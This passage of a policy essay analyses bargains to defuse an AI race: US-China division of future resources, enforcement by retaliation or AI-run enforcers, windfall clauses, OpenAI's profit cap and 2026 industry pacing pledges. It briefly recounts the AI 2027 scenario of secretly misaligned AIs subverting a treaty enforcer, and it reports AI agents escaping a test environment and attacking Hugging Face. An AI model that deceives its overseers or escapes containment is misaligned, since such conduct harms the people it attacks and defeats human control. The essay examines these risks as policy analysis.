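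But the gain from an immediate deal is small. A deal always divides the same 10,000 units, and delay only makes the shares less certain. The two minimum offers that would persuade the powers not to wait add up to about 9,850 units, so an immediate deal gains them about 150 in total. Governments that needed a year to test their inspection methods might reasonably give that up. The danger is that a sudden breakthrough could settle the contest while they are still testing.

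### When a power wants as much as possible

Everything so far assumes that states care about the order of magnitude of what they control. The next table extends the example to states that value resources differently. Its figures aren't in Forethought's paper.

| How value grows with resources | Sure amount worth as much as an even gamble | Odds at which both accept an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 100 | 8% to 92% |
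| Square root | 2,550 | 30% to 70% |
| Linear | 5,000.5 | none |

A linear power, which values every additional unit equally, values the even gamble at 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 1 = 5,000.5 units, half a unit more than the deal gives it. If both powers are linear, their minimum acceptable shares add up to 10,001 units whatever the odds, so no division of 10,000 satisfies both.

The United States and China could still reach a deal if one of them had linear utility in resources. If each had an even chance of winning the race, a United States with linear utility would insist on just over half of the resources, and a China with logarithmic utility would accept anything above 100 units. The country that minded risk less could demand better terms, so each government would have a reason to exaggerate its appetite for risk.

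Even two powers that value resources linearly could gain from a deal if it made a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a catastrophe would leave both with nothing, and the risk is 30 per cent if they race but 10 per cent if fixed shares let them work carefully. Racing is then worth about 3,500 units to each power, and an even split is worth 4,500. For governments that take the loss of control seriously, the original example understates the case for a deal.

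Forethought also assumes that both powers agree on the odds, though rivals seldom do. Disagreement matters less if their utility is logarithmic than if it is linear. If two powers with logarithmic utility each believed they had a 90 per cent chance of winning, each would demand 3,981 units, and together they would demand less than the 10,000 available. If two powers with linear utility each believed they had a 60 per cent chance, they would demand about 12,000 units between them.

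It is hard to say whether governments have anything like logarithmic utility. The figure of 100 units also depends on the loser keeping only 1 unit. If the loser kept 100, racing would be worth as much as a guaranteed 1,000 units. A government that feared what its rival would do with 5,000 units would also value an even split at less than the formula implies.

### Keeping a promise that no court can enforce

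Countries keep some treaties because they fear sanctions or damage to their reputations, but these would do little to deter a country that could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the agreement. A deal to divide future resources would need a stronger way to ensure compliance.

A power that gains a lot from the deal is also easier to hold to it. Suppose a power has 5,000 units under the deal and could try to seize all 10,000, but would be left with 1 if it failed. With logarithmic utility, it should try only if it is more than 92 per cent sure of success. The threshold is 70 per cent with square-root utility and 50 per cent with linear utility. These thresholds also depend on the punishment. If the power would lose only half of its share by failing, then even with logarithmic utility it should try once its chance of success passed 50 per cent. Enforcement therefore has to make success uncertain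 and punish failed attempts severely.

#### Balanced growth with retaliation

The powers could agree to grow in proportion, and each could retaliate whenever the other grew too fast or took too much. This turns a single decision into a repeated game. Suppose keeping the terms is worth 3 a year to each power, cheating is worth 4 in the year it happens, and the hostility that follows is worth 1 a year. Cheating therefore gains a power 1 in the first year and loses it 2 in every later year. A power will keep the terms if it values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's.

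Forethought lists three conditions for such a deal to work. Each power must be able to observe the other's resources and capabilities, no single violation can be decisive, and both must care enough about the future. Cold War treaties that limited nuclear arsenals met the first condition through satellites and inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped with the second by limiting defences, which kept each side vulnerable to the other. The United States and China could similarly keep some ability to disable each other's AI systems, as in the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

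The deal fails if one power can secretly build what it needs to break away. If the first violation is decisive, the other power can't retaliate, and a more patient power then has more reason to violate the deal because it cares more about owning everything forever. Rapid progress would also make secret work harder to detect. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, an inspector who visited every six months would miss the equivalent of five years' research between visits.

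#### Staged renegotiation

A first deal could cover only resources that will be useful within about 20 years and commit both countries to negotiate again near the end of that period. This would limit the damage if a government has misjudged its interests. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica would turn out to be. *How to make the future better* gives the example of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the agreements took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

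An expiry date also gives both powers a reason to race. If the United States had a 90 per cent chance of winning when the deal ended, and the powers then divided the gain evenly, it would receive 6,989 units instead of 5,000. Each power could spend the whole term trying to become the favourite before the next talks, and the first deal might collapse before it expired. Intelsat's members weren't similarly tempted, because a better bargaining position in satellite communications wouldn't have let one of them dominate the rest.

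#### AI systems that bind their own makers

A government could put an AI system in charge of retaliation, so that it would happen even if the country's human leaders no longer saw any point in it. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand", which could launch nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders, was a crude version of this. An AI system could also impose a small penalty for a small violation.

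Forethought also suggests that each power install the terms of the deal in AI systems able to damage that power itself. If China broke the deal, a Chinese system would inflict enough harm to leave China worse off than if it had kept the deal. The winner could then no longer simply change its mind, as Alice could after making her promise to Bob.

American inspectors would have to confirm that the Chinese system would punish China for breaking the deal and that nobody in Beijing had a hidden way to switch it off. This would be harder than counting missiles, because they would have to examine an AI system's goals. The system would also have to identify violations accurately. If it mistook ordinary research for a violation, it could attack a country that had kept its word. The deal is also most valuable early in an intelligence explosion, when nobody has had much chance to test such a system.

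#### A jointly built enforcer

The two powers could instead create an impartial military force, strong enough to deter either of them and run by AI systems bound to enforce the treaty. No such force has ever been practical, because one strong enough to discipline great powers would be so valuable to control that each power would try to capture it. Forethought thinks AI could reduce this danger, because the powers would design the AI systems' motives together and could in principle make those motives tamper-proof and easy to verify.

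That is a lot to ask of alignment research, since people can't tell from a system's behaviour which goals it has. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, American and Chinese AI systems design a joint successor that is supposed to enforce a peace treaty. Both designers are secretly misaligned, so the successor serves their goals, and humanity dies. The story isn't evidence of how likely this is, but governments that couldn't build an enforcer without AI would also struggle to judge whether the AI had built what they asked for.

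*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes a way to keep a treaty's enforcer in check. The enforcer, an international body, would control computing power and AI models and could cut off access to them. States would keep collective off-switches and, in extreme cases, the ability to intervene alone. These powers would protect states against a tyrannical enforcer, but a state that could overpower the enforcer could also break the treaty.

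#### Joint development

Goldstein and Salib (2025), whom Forethought cites, propose that major powers that might otherwise race develop frontier AI together. If there is only one project, neither country can win by finishing first. Forethought compares such a merger to European integration, in which states gradually combined their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make war between them less thinkable.

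A reader's comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes*, a forum post about the same paper, proposes that the United States and China go further and build a single "consensus" superintelligence aligned to "the good". The reader admits that this is far outside current politics but thinks it is not much less feasible than dividing resources and would also solve the enforcement problem. Unlike dividing resources, though, it would require the two governments to agree on what is good, or at least on a procedure for finding out, such as CEV.

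Joint development could fail if either government secretly started a second project, using what its engineers had learned about building the system. If the partnership then broke down, the two countries would be more closely matched than before. In the 2013 model, this makes a race more dangerous when capabilities are publicly known. The United States and China might also have a few years to build trust, whereas European governments had decades.

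### How reliable a deal has to be

Forethought is fairly unsure whether any of this would work but more hopeful than not, especially if the powers combined several methods. It adds that a deal doesn't have to be certain to hold. How likely it has to be depends on how it might fail. If failure means that the other power cheats and leaves its partner with 1 unit, then in the original example a deal worth 3.70 if it holds beats a gamble worth 2 when its chance of holding is above 54 per cent. If failure only returns both powers to an even race, any chance of success is worth taking. In the first case, a linear power would refuse even a deal certain to hold, because it values the gamble at half a unit more.

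Governments should therefore care a lot about when they would discover a violation. A deal that tends to collapse early, while both sides can still compete, is much safer to sign than one that seems to hold until one side wins.

### Deciding before anyone is ready

The main objection to an early deal is that it would settle enormous decisions before people understood them. Whichever power would have won the race will regret an even split, but that doesn't make the deal a mistake, any more than never having a fire makes it a mistake to have bought insurance. Forethought worries more that a party will later realize it reasoned poorly even given what it knew at the time. For example, a government might sign away resources because it couldn't imagine a use for them, or because it followed AI advice it didn't understand.

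In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little money, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Claims on distant stars would be even harder to value, and officials would be trading them on behalf of people who might never have a say.

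Leaving the question open is also risky, because if one power wins everything, its rulers will decide alone, perhaps in a hurry and perhaps permanently. Two surviving systems would at least allow comparison, competition and moral trade, in which each side gives way on what it cares about less. Somebody unsure which values are right therefore has a reason to prefer a divided future to a gamble on one system.

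A treaty that assigned most future resources to the United States and China could leave countries such as India or Brazil with very little, contrary to Forethought's starting idea that a voluntary deal improves the prospects of its parties and hurts nobody else. Those countries might still fare better than under a single victor. For resources in space, *How to make the future better* instead suggests establishing that the Outer Space Treaty makes it illegal to claim them simply by taking them. That would postpone the division, but somebody would still have to enforce the rule against a power with a decisive advantage.

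Forethought proposes several safeguards, mostly with private deals in mind:

- Only people who show that they understand a deal could enter it.
- A later review could cancel a deal that was clearly unwise when the parties made it.
- A cap, perhaps 10 per cent, would limit the share of future resources that anyone could commit.
- Rules could stop owners from using their resources to build weapons or cause serious harm.

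Some of these are hard to apply to states. Nobody could make a government pass a test of its wisdom. A cancellation clause would tempt whichever power had pulled ahead to argue that the original deal was unwise, so the clause could undo the commitment just when it began to matter. The two powers could leave the judgement to a future AI model, as Forethought suggests for private deals, but they would have to agree on the model.

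Suppose a treaty caps what the winner owes the loser at 10 per cent, so that one gets 9,000 units and the other 1,000. With even odds and logarithmic utility, each power's expected utility is 0.5 × 3.95 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.48, which is worth about the same as getting 3,000 units for certain. That is less than the 5,000 from an even split but thirty times what racing for everything is worth. The treaty also leaves nine tenths of the resources uncommitted, so a mistake in it would do less harm.

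A capped deal would also be easier to enforce. A winner with 9,000 units gains little by seizing the last 1,000, and if a failed attempt would leave it with 1 unit, it should try only if it is about 99 per cent sure of success. The deal reduces the difference in value between winning and losing from 4 to 0.95, which removes about three quarters of the reason to race. For two powers that value resources linearly, the difference would fall much less, from 9,999 units to 8,000.

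### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have discussed AI repeatedly in 2026, but they haven't announced any talks about sharing what it might produce. In May, after President Donald Trump's state visit to China, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US hold dialogue*.

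The two governments went a little further when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean that the two governments were negotiating about systems far beyond human abilities.

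The channel could be useful if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other. But Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Even if the channel worked, each government would learn about the other's accidents but little about its progress, which both would need to observe under a deal based on balanced growth.

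In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also mentioned keeping human judgement in command of the technology. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported his speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Of everything announced so far, this exchange comes closest to what a resource-sharing deal would need, since inspectors from both countries would have to trust the same tests.

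Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for better coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability".

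The next day Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Straits Times's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent also said the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

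The United States is meanwhile trying to widen that lead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. In the model, a government that raises its own chance of winning also raises the share it can demand. But VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought the modest results of the September summit might already be near the limit of what the relationship allowed.

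Optimism on both sides wouldn't by itself prevent a deal between two powers with logarithmic utility. If the United States put its chance of winning at 95 per cent and China put its own at 50, their minimum demands would still leave more than a third of the resources to divide. The absence of any such negotiation suggests that the governments either don't see their rivalry as a gamble for everything or see no way to enforce a division. Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA, and he would very likely put any jointly built enforcer in that category.

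Much of the present cooperation depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem while both were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But Trump has two years left in office, and a deal to divide future resources would have to bind governments that neither man will lead.

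## Windfall clauses and profit caps

No court could make the United States or China keep a deal to divide future resources, but AI companies already operate under contract law, so a company could bind itself to share its profits long before it had any. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out such a promise, building on an idea that EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* credits to Nick Bostrom. A firm that signs agrees to give away a rising share of its profits if they ever become a large fraction of the world's output.

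The windfall clause was proposed mainly out of worry about mass unemployment and extreme inequality, so the winner's windfall would go to humanity in general, not to the developer that lost the race. But a developer that cared about how the winner spent the money would have less to lose by coming second, so the clause might also make a race safer.

### What a firm would owe

O’Keefe and colleagues offer the following schedule as an illustration. World output here means gross world product, the combined GDP of all countries.

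| Annual profit as a share of world output | Portion of profit in this band that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 per cent of world output, so Apple would have owed nothing. At the time, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the second band, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that had reached the third.

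Suppose a firm makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.412 trillion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. In total, it owes $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

Signing costs little while such profits remain unlikely. If a firm had a 1 per cent chance of owing that amount every year from 2060 onwards, and discounted future payments by 10 per cent a year, the promise would cost it about $649 million today. By comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave about $414 million that year. With a 10 per cent chance, the promise would cost about $6.5 billion. A firm, like the two powers in Forethought's proposal, therefore has most reason to sign before it expects to win.

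### Whether a court would enforce it

The clause would be a contract between the firm and a "distributor", an organisation that receives the money and spends it. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware law because many large American companies are incorporated there. Delaware courts expect a company's gifts to be reasonable. They use the federal limit on tax deductions for gifts, 10 per cent of taxable income, as a guide. A large windfall payment could exceed that limit.

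Proponents of the Windfall Clause argue that a court should judge a firm's promise by its expected cost when the firm signed. In 2005, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax, although investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year. The options were probably reasonable pay when Facebook granted them, and the same reasoning would protect a Windfall Clause.

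If the distributor agrees to do something in return, such as setting up charitable programmes, the clause is an ordinary contract. Otherwise, it could rest on promissory estoppel, a doctrine that lets courts enforce a promise when the person making it should have expected others to rely on it. American courts have traditionally favoured enforcing promises to charities. Shareholders might ask a court to block the payments, but O'Keefe and colleagues expect it to refuse, because blocking them would harm innocent recipients. They admit that a court might depart from precedent for such an unusual contract.

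A firm could also try to avoid paying by moving profits to a subsidiary, but the clause could cover subsidiaries too. If the firm sold its AI to a company that hadn't signed, the sale price would count as profit. It is harder to guard against a firm that has become powerful enough to bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the distributor part ownership of the firm and access to any AI that could help the firm in court. But a distributor suing the firm could hardly rely on legal advice from a superintelligence that served the firm.

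### When firms gain by signing

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds the clause to the 2013 race model. The winner gives away a share τ of its prize. "Donation enmity", written here as d, measures how firms regard the donated part. At 0, a donation is as good as keeping the money, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. If the AI is safe, the winner and loser receive

winner: 1 − τd

loser: 1 − τd − e(1 − τ).

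The gap between them shrinks from e to e(1 − τ). Measured against the winner's payoff, enmity becomes

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If d is 1, enmity is still e, so the clause has no effect on safety. This is an extreme case, because the executives would at least survive a donation. For any lower d, a larger pledge reduces enmity, and pledging the entire prize eliminates it. In the version of the model where everyone's capability is public, the winner then takes every precaution.

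A firm that pledges everything expects 1 − d, so it gains by signing if that is more than it expects from racing without a clause. With two firms, μ = 2, e = 0.5 and public capabilities, each expects about 0.58 from racing, so both gain by signing if d is below about 0.42.

The clause is more attractive in more dangerous races, because firms have less to lose by giving up the prize. If μ is 1 and e is 1, the race is worth only 0.17 to each firm, and both would gain from a full pledge even if they thought a donation was 80 per cent as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* warns policymakers not to make a race more dangerous in order to persuade firms to sign, since the negotiations might fail.

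The schedule that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed would do much less. In the $5 trillion example, τ is slightly below 0.1. Even if firms valued donations as highly as their own profits, enmity would fall only from 1 to 0.90. For two teams with μ = 1 and no information about capabilities, that would lower the risk of catastrophe from 50 to about 45 per cent.

Firms might also sign after they learn who is ahead. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader expects 0.4 without a clause and the runner-up expects 0.2. If both firms value donations half as much as profits they keep, a pledge of three quarters of the prize lets the leader take every precaution, which raises the leader's expected payoff to 0.625 and the runner-up's to 0.5. But a leader already far enough ahead to be completely safe would lose by signing.

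The clause could take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm is bound before its rivals are. Signing first would then carry little risk, but a single refusal would keep the clause from taking effect.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* calls an early clause credible because firms seldom want to abandon it when they learn more about one another's capabilities. This reasoning applies only before someone wins. After building a safe AI, the leader in the example above has the same reason as Alice to keep everything, because the whole prize is worth 1 to it and paying would leave it with 0.625.

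### How large a share the loser would need

The same method can show what would happen if the winner paid the loser instead of charity, although the 2021 paper doesn't include this calculation. Suppose two teams each care only about their own share of the prize, so e is 1 without a promise. Let μ be 1, and suppose neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Each promises to give the loser a share σ of the prize if its own AI succeeds.

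The winner keeps 1 − σ and the loser gets σ, so losing safely is worth σ/(1 − σ) times as much as winning. Enmity is therefore

1 − σ/(1 − σ) = (1 − 2σ)/(1 − σ).

Putting this into the 2013 formula for uninformed teams gives the following results.

| Share promised to the loser | Enmity | Risk of catastrophe | Each team's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| One tenth | 0.89 | 44% | 0.28 |
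| One quarter | 0.67 | 25% | 0.38 |
| One third | 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 |

Promising a third of the prize doubles what each team expects to receive, because the AI is then certain to be safe. Promising only a tenth lowers the risk of an unsafe AI by about 6 percentage points, while raising the share from a quarter to a third removes the remaining 25 points.

The promise is less effective if each team knows its own capability. With a third promised to the loser, the risk is still 56 per cent, and even an equal split leaves it at 33 per cent, because each team fears a less careful rival.

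### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

OpenAI tried something similar when it began taking investors' money. In March 2019, it announced that returns for investors and employees would be capped, and that any profit beyond the cap would belong to the nonprofit that controlled the company (OpenAI, 2019). The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $1 million could receive at most $100 million.

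OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors and negotiated them individually. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested that summer, was not part of the first round. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that collects public statements about the cap, Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits". The post also cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not confirmed. At that rate, the cap would double in less than four years and grow sixfold in ten.

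O'Keefe and colleagues treated the cap as a variant of their clause. The cap was stricter in one respect, because the nonprofit would receive everything above the limit instead of 20 or 50 per cent. But the nonprofit also controlled OpenAI. If OpenAI had won the race, the same board would have overseen both the superintelligence and the surplus money, so the cap would have done little to reassure a rival that distrusted the board.

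Rivals also had no say in whether the cap stayed in place. It was an arrangement among OpenAI, its nonprofit and its investors, and OpenAI warned in the 2019 announcement that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

### Why OpenAI removed the cap

In May 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would replace the cap with ordinary shares. He said the old structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not now that there were many strong AGI companies. He also said that easier access to capital would help OpenAI pursue mergers and acquisitions (Fortune, 2025).

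In the models, more competitors usually make a race more dangerous and give firms more to gain from a shared clause. Altman's reason would therefore support capping every company, but it is also a good reason for one company not to cap itself alone. O'Keefe and colleagues had warned that investors might prefer firms that hadn't signed, because they could offer higher returns. They suggested paying the distributor in shares, so that a firm could still sell new investors shares with a stronger claim on its profits.

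OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. Its chairman, Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that it followed nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which led OpenAI to make several changes to the plan. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the resulting ownership:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion.
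- Microsoft held about 27 per cent.
- Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent.

The Foundation also received a warrant that will give it a significant additional stake if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation plans to start by spending $25 billion on health research and protecting society against risks from AI.

Whether the Foundation gained from the exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose a simplified company's investors could receive at most $100 billion under a cap. If the company eventually pays out $100 billion in total, a nonprofit gets nothing under the cap but $26 billion from a 26 per cent stake. If it pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets $900 billion under the cap but $260 billion from the stake. Ignoring the warrant, the stake is better for the nonprofit only if the total payout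 is below about $135 billion.

The new arrangement gives the Foundation money sooner, and Taylor presents access to major resources "before AGI arrives" as one of its benefits. But the cap was meant for an enormous windfall, and in that case the new arrangement gives less away. Investors' gains are no longer capped, so they have more reason to want OpenAI to finish first.

### Public wealth funds

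Jason, a product manager who proposed his own version of the Windfall Clause on an online forum, says that the original has "mostly sat on the shelf". Most of the prominent recent proposals would involve the government. In 2025, Senator Kelly's office published a plan for an "AI Horizon Fund" paid for by industry. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund". According to the newsletter *Wind of change*, AI companies would voluntarily donate shares to the government-run fund, which would pay dividends to American citizens. Brave New Coin reports that OpenAI also called on leading AI companies to commit explicitly to sharing wealth and giving to charity over the long term.

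On 1 June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would go much further. It would use a tax to transfer half the shares in the companies it covers to a public fund, and would guarantee the fund seats on their boards. According to LPE Project, Altman met Sanders and agreed in principle to some public ownership, though not to 50 per cent, and President Trump said he liked the idea. In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the American government a stake, as Morin (2026) recounts in a newsletter.

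Prospect doubts that such a fund could replace the wages people might lose. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, so even modest job losses could cost workers more than the fund earned. The magazine suggests that AI companies may support the idea mainly to fend off regulation.

A compulsory fund would solve the problem of one company capping its profits while its competitors don't. It could also ease the race among American companies by reducing what their owners gain from winning. It would do little to ease the race with China, because the dividends would go to Americans. An American victory would frighten the Chinese government no less, and the American government would have a financial reason to want its companies to win. O'Keefe and colleagues preferred a clause that pays people everywhere, partly because national taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects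 them.

### Sharing the money without sharing control

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause shares the profits from AI but not control of it. Even if a firm paid in shares, the shares would carry no votes. The winner could keep its promise and still decide alone what its superintelligence should do.

Suppose that, to each team, money is half the value of the prize and control over the AI's goals is the other half. If the winner gives the loser half of the money, the loser receives only a quarter of the prize. In the earlier example with two uninformed teams, this lowers the risk from 50 to 25 per cent. The winner would have to hand over two thirds of the money to remove the risk completely. If money is only a quarter of the prize, splitting it equally leaves the risk at 42 per cent.

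These figures hold only if money can make up for a loss of control, which some people would deny. For example, a share of the profits wouldn't have addressed Sutskever and Brockman's objection to Musk's control of OpenAI.

Control of a superintelligence can also determine whether the loser keeps the money. If the superintelligence could overpower courts and governments, the loser's income would depend on the goals the winner had given it.

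Some proposals do share part of the control. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a "Sovereign Automation Fund" that would buy shares in AI companies and give people, perhaps everyone in the world, votes they couldn't sell. But a meaningful stake would be extremely expensive, and company boards often use legal defences to stop an outsider from acquiring even 10 or 15 per cent. The share structure of Alphabet, Google's parent company, rules out such a purchase.

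The Sanders bill would get around these defences by law, and its board seats could let the public fund block some decisions. However, the seats would give foreign rivals no say. The directors would also need to know what goals the company was giving its AI and act before the system became too powerful to change.

The OpenAI Foundation already has more formal power than the board seats would provide. It appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. But when the restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's own directors also sat on the company's board, so the directors were largely supervising themselves.

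## Agreements among AI companies to slow down together

Sharing the profits from a superintelligence would make losing the race less bad. AI companies could instead agree to slow down, with each spending longer on safety because the others do too. This would not require them to agree on any goals or give away any money. In 2026 the heads of several leading companies publicly supported the idea, but their statements would not stop a company from speeding up again if it changed its mind.

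### From Anthropic's pledge to a call for pacing

Anthropic began with a promise about its own conduct, the Responsible Scaling Policy it published in September 2023. It said it would test models for dangerous capabilities and hold back any that were too risky until it had adequate safeguards. It later weakened parts of the policy. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safety measures, including detailed warning signs, before it had models that needed the third. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but had not published those warning signs. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated.

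In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over a competitor. The 2013 model suggests that a company that far ahead would have little reason to cut corners anyway.

By July, many people in the industry were saying that no company could slow down alone. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed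 "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they didn't ask for a stop or a pause. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that the world might need to pace AI at some point.

On 12 September, Amodei wrote that companies had to slow down now. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and an accident that summer had alarmed him. In July about 1,200 AI agents had escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He proposed three steps:

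1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", and DeepMind's Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

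When Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model on 30 November, he also described other measures. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make later models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety-related work and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

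OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. The company called for limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and said developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over the future, and it thinks every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

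### What the statements oblige anyone to do

"Pacing the Frontier" is a request to the government from individual employees, so it doesn't oblige them or their employers to slow down. Musk's three-word statement contains no promise. Altman promised to admit evaluators, but not to develop AI at any particular speed. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September, advocated steps similar to Anthropic's. But MercoPress's *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, so the companies can break it without penalty.

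OpenAI's proposal is just as vague. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that didn't.

Anthropic has taken concrete steps by delaying a training run and letting in evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. But it decided on both measures by itself and could reverse them without anyone else's agreement. It will begin training in January if it is satisfied with its own progress. The 14-day wait is a trial and is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

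The delay is still a real sacrifice. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google must have started developing those models well before Anthropic announced its delay, so the releases are little evidence of whether Anthropic's example will influence Google.

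None of these statements offers to slow down if a named rival does the same, which is the kind of promise that worked best in the earlier models. OpenAI's old Charter promise to assist a rival at least specified what the company would do and roughly when.

Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successor. Officials could block the training or release of a model that didn't meet safety standards appropriate to its capabilities. Such a law would bind Anthropic's American competitors as well as Anthropic, but so far it is only a proposal.

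### Why an agreement might be illegal

A binding agreement among AI companies to slow down might break American antitrust law. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a court could view it as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which would raise problems under the Sherman Act. Existing exemptions, such as the one in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offer only partial protection.

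Amodei had foreseen this and asked the government to mediate, "or at least enable", talks between the laboratories. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Trump called the idea that AI might take over the world and destroy humanity a hoax.

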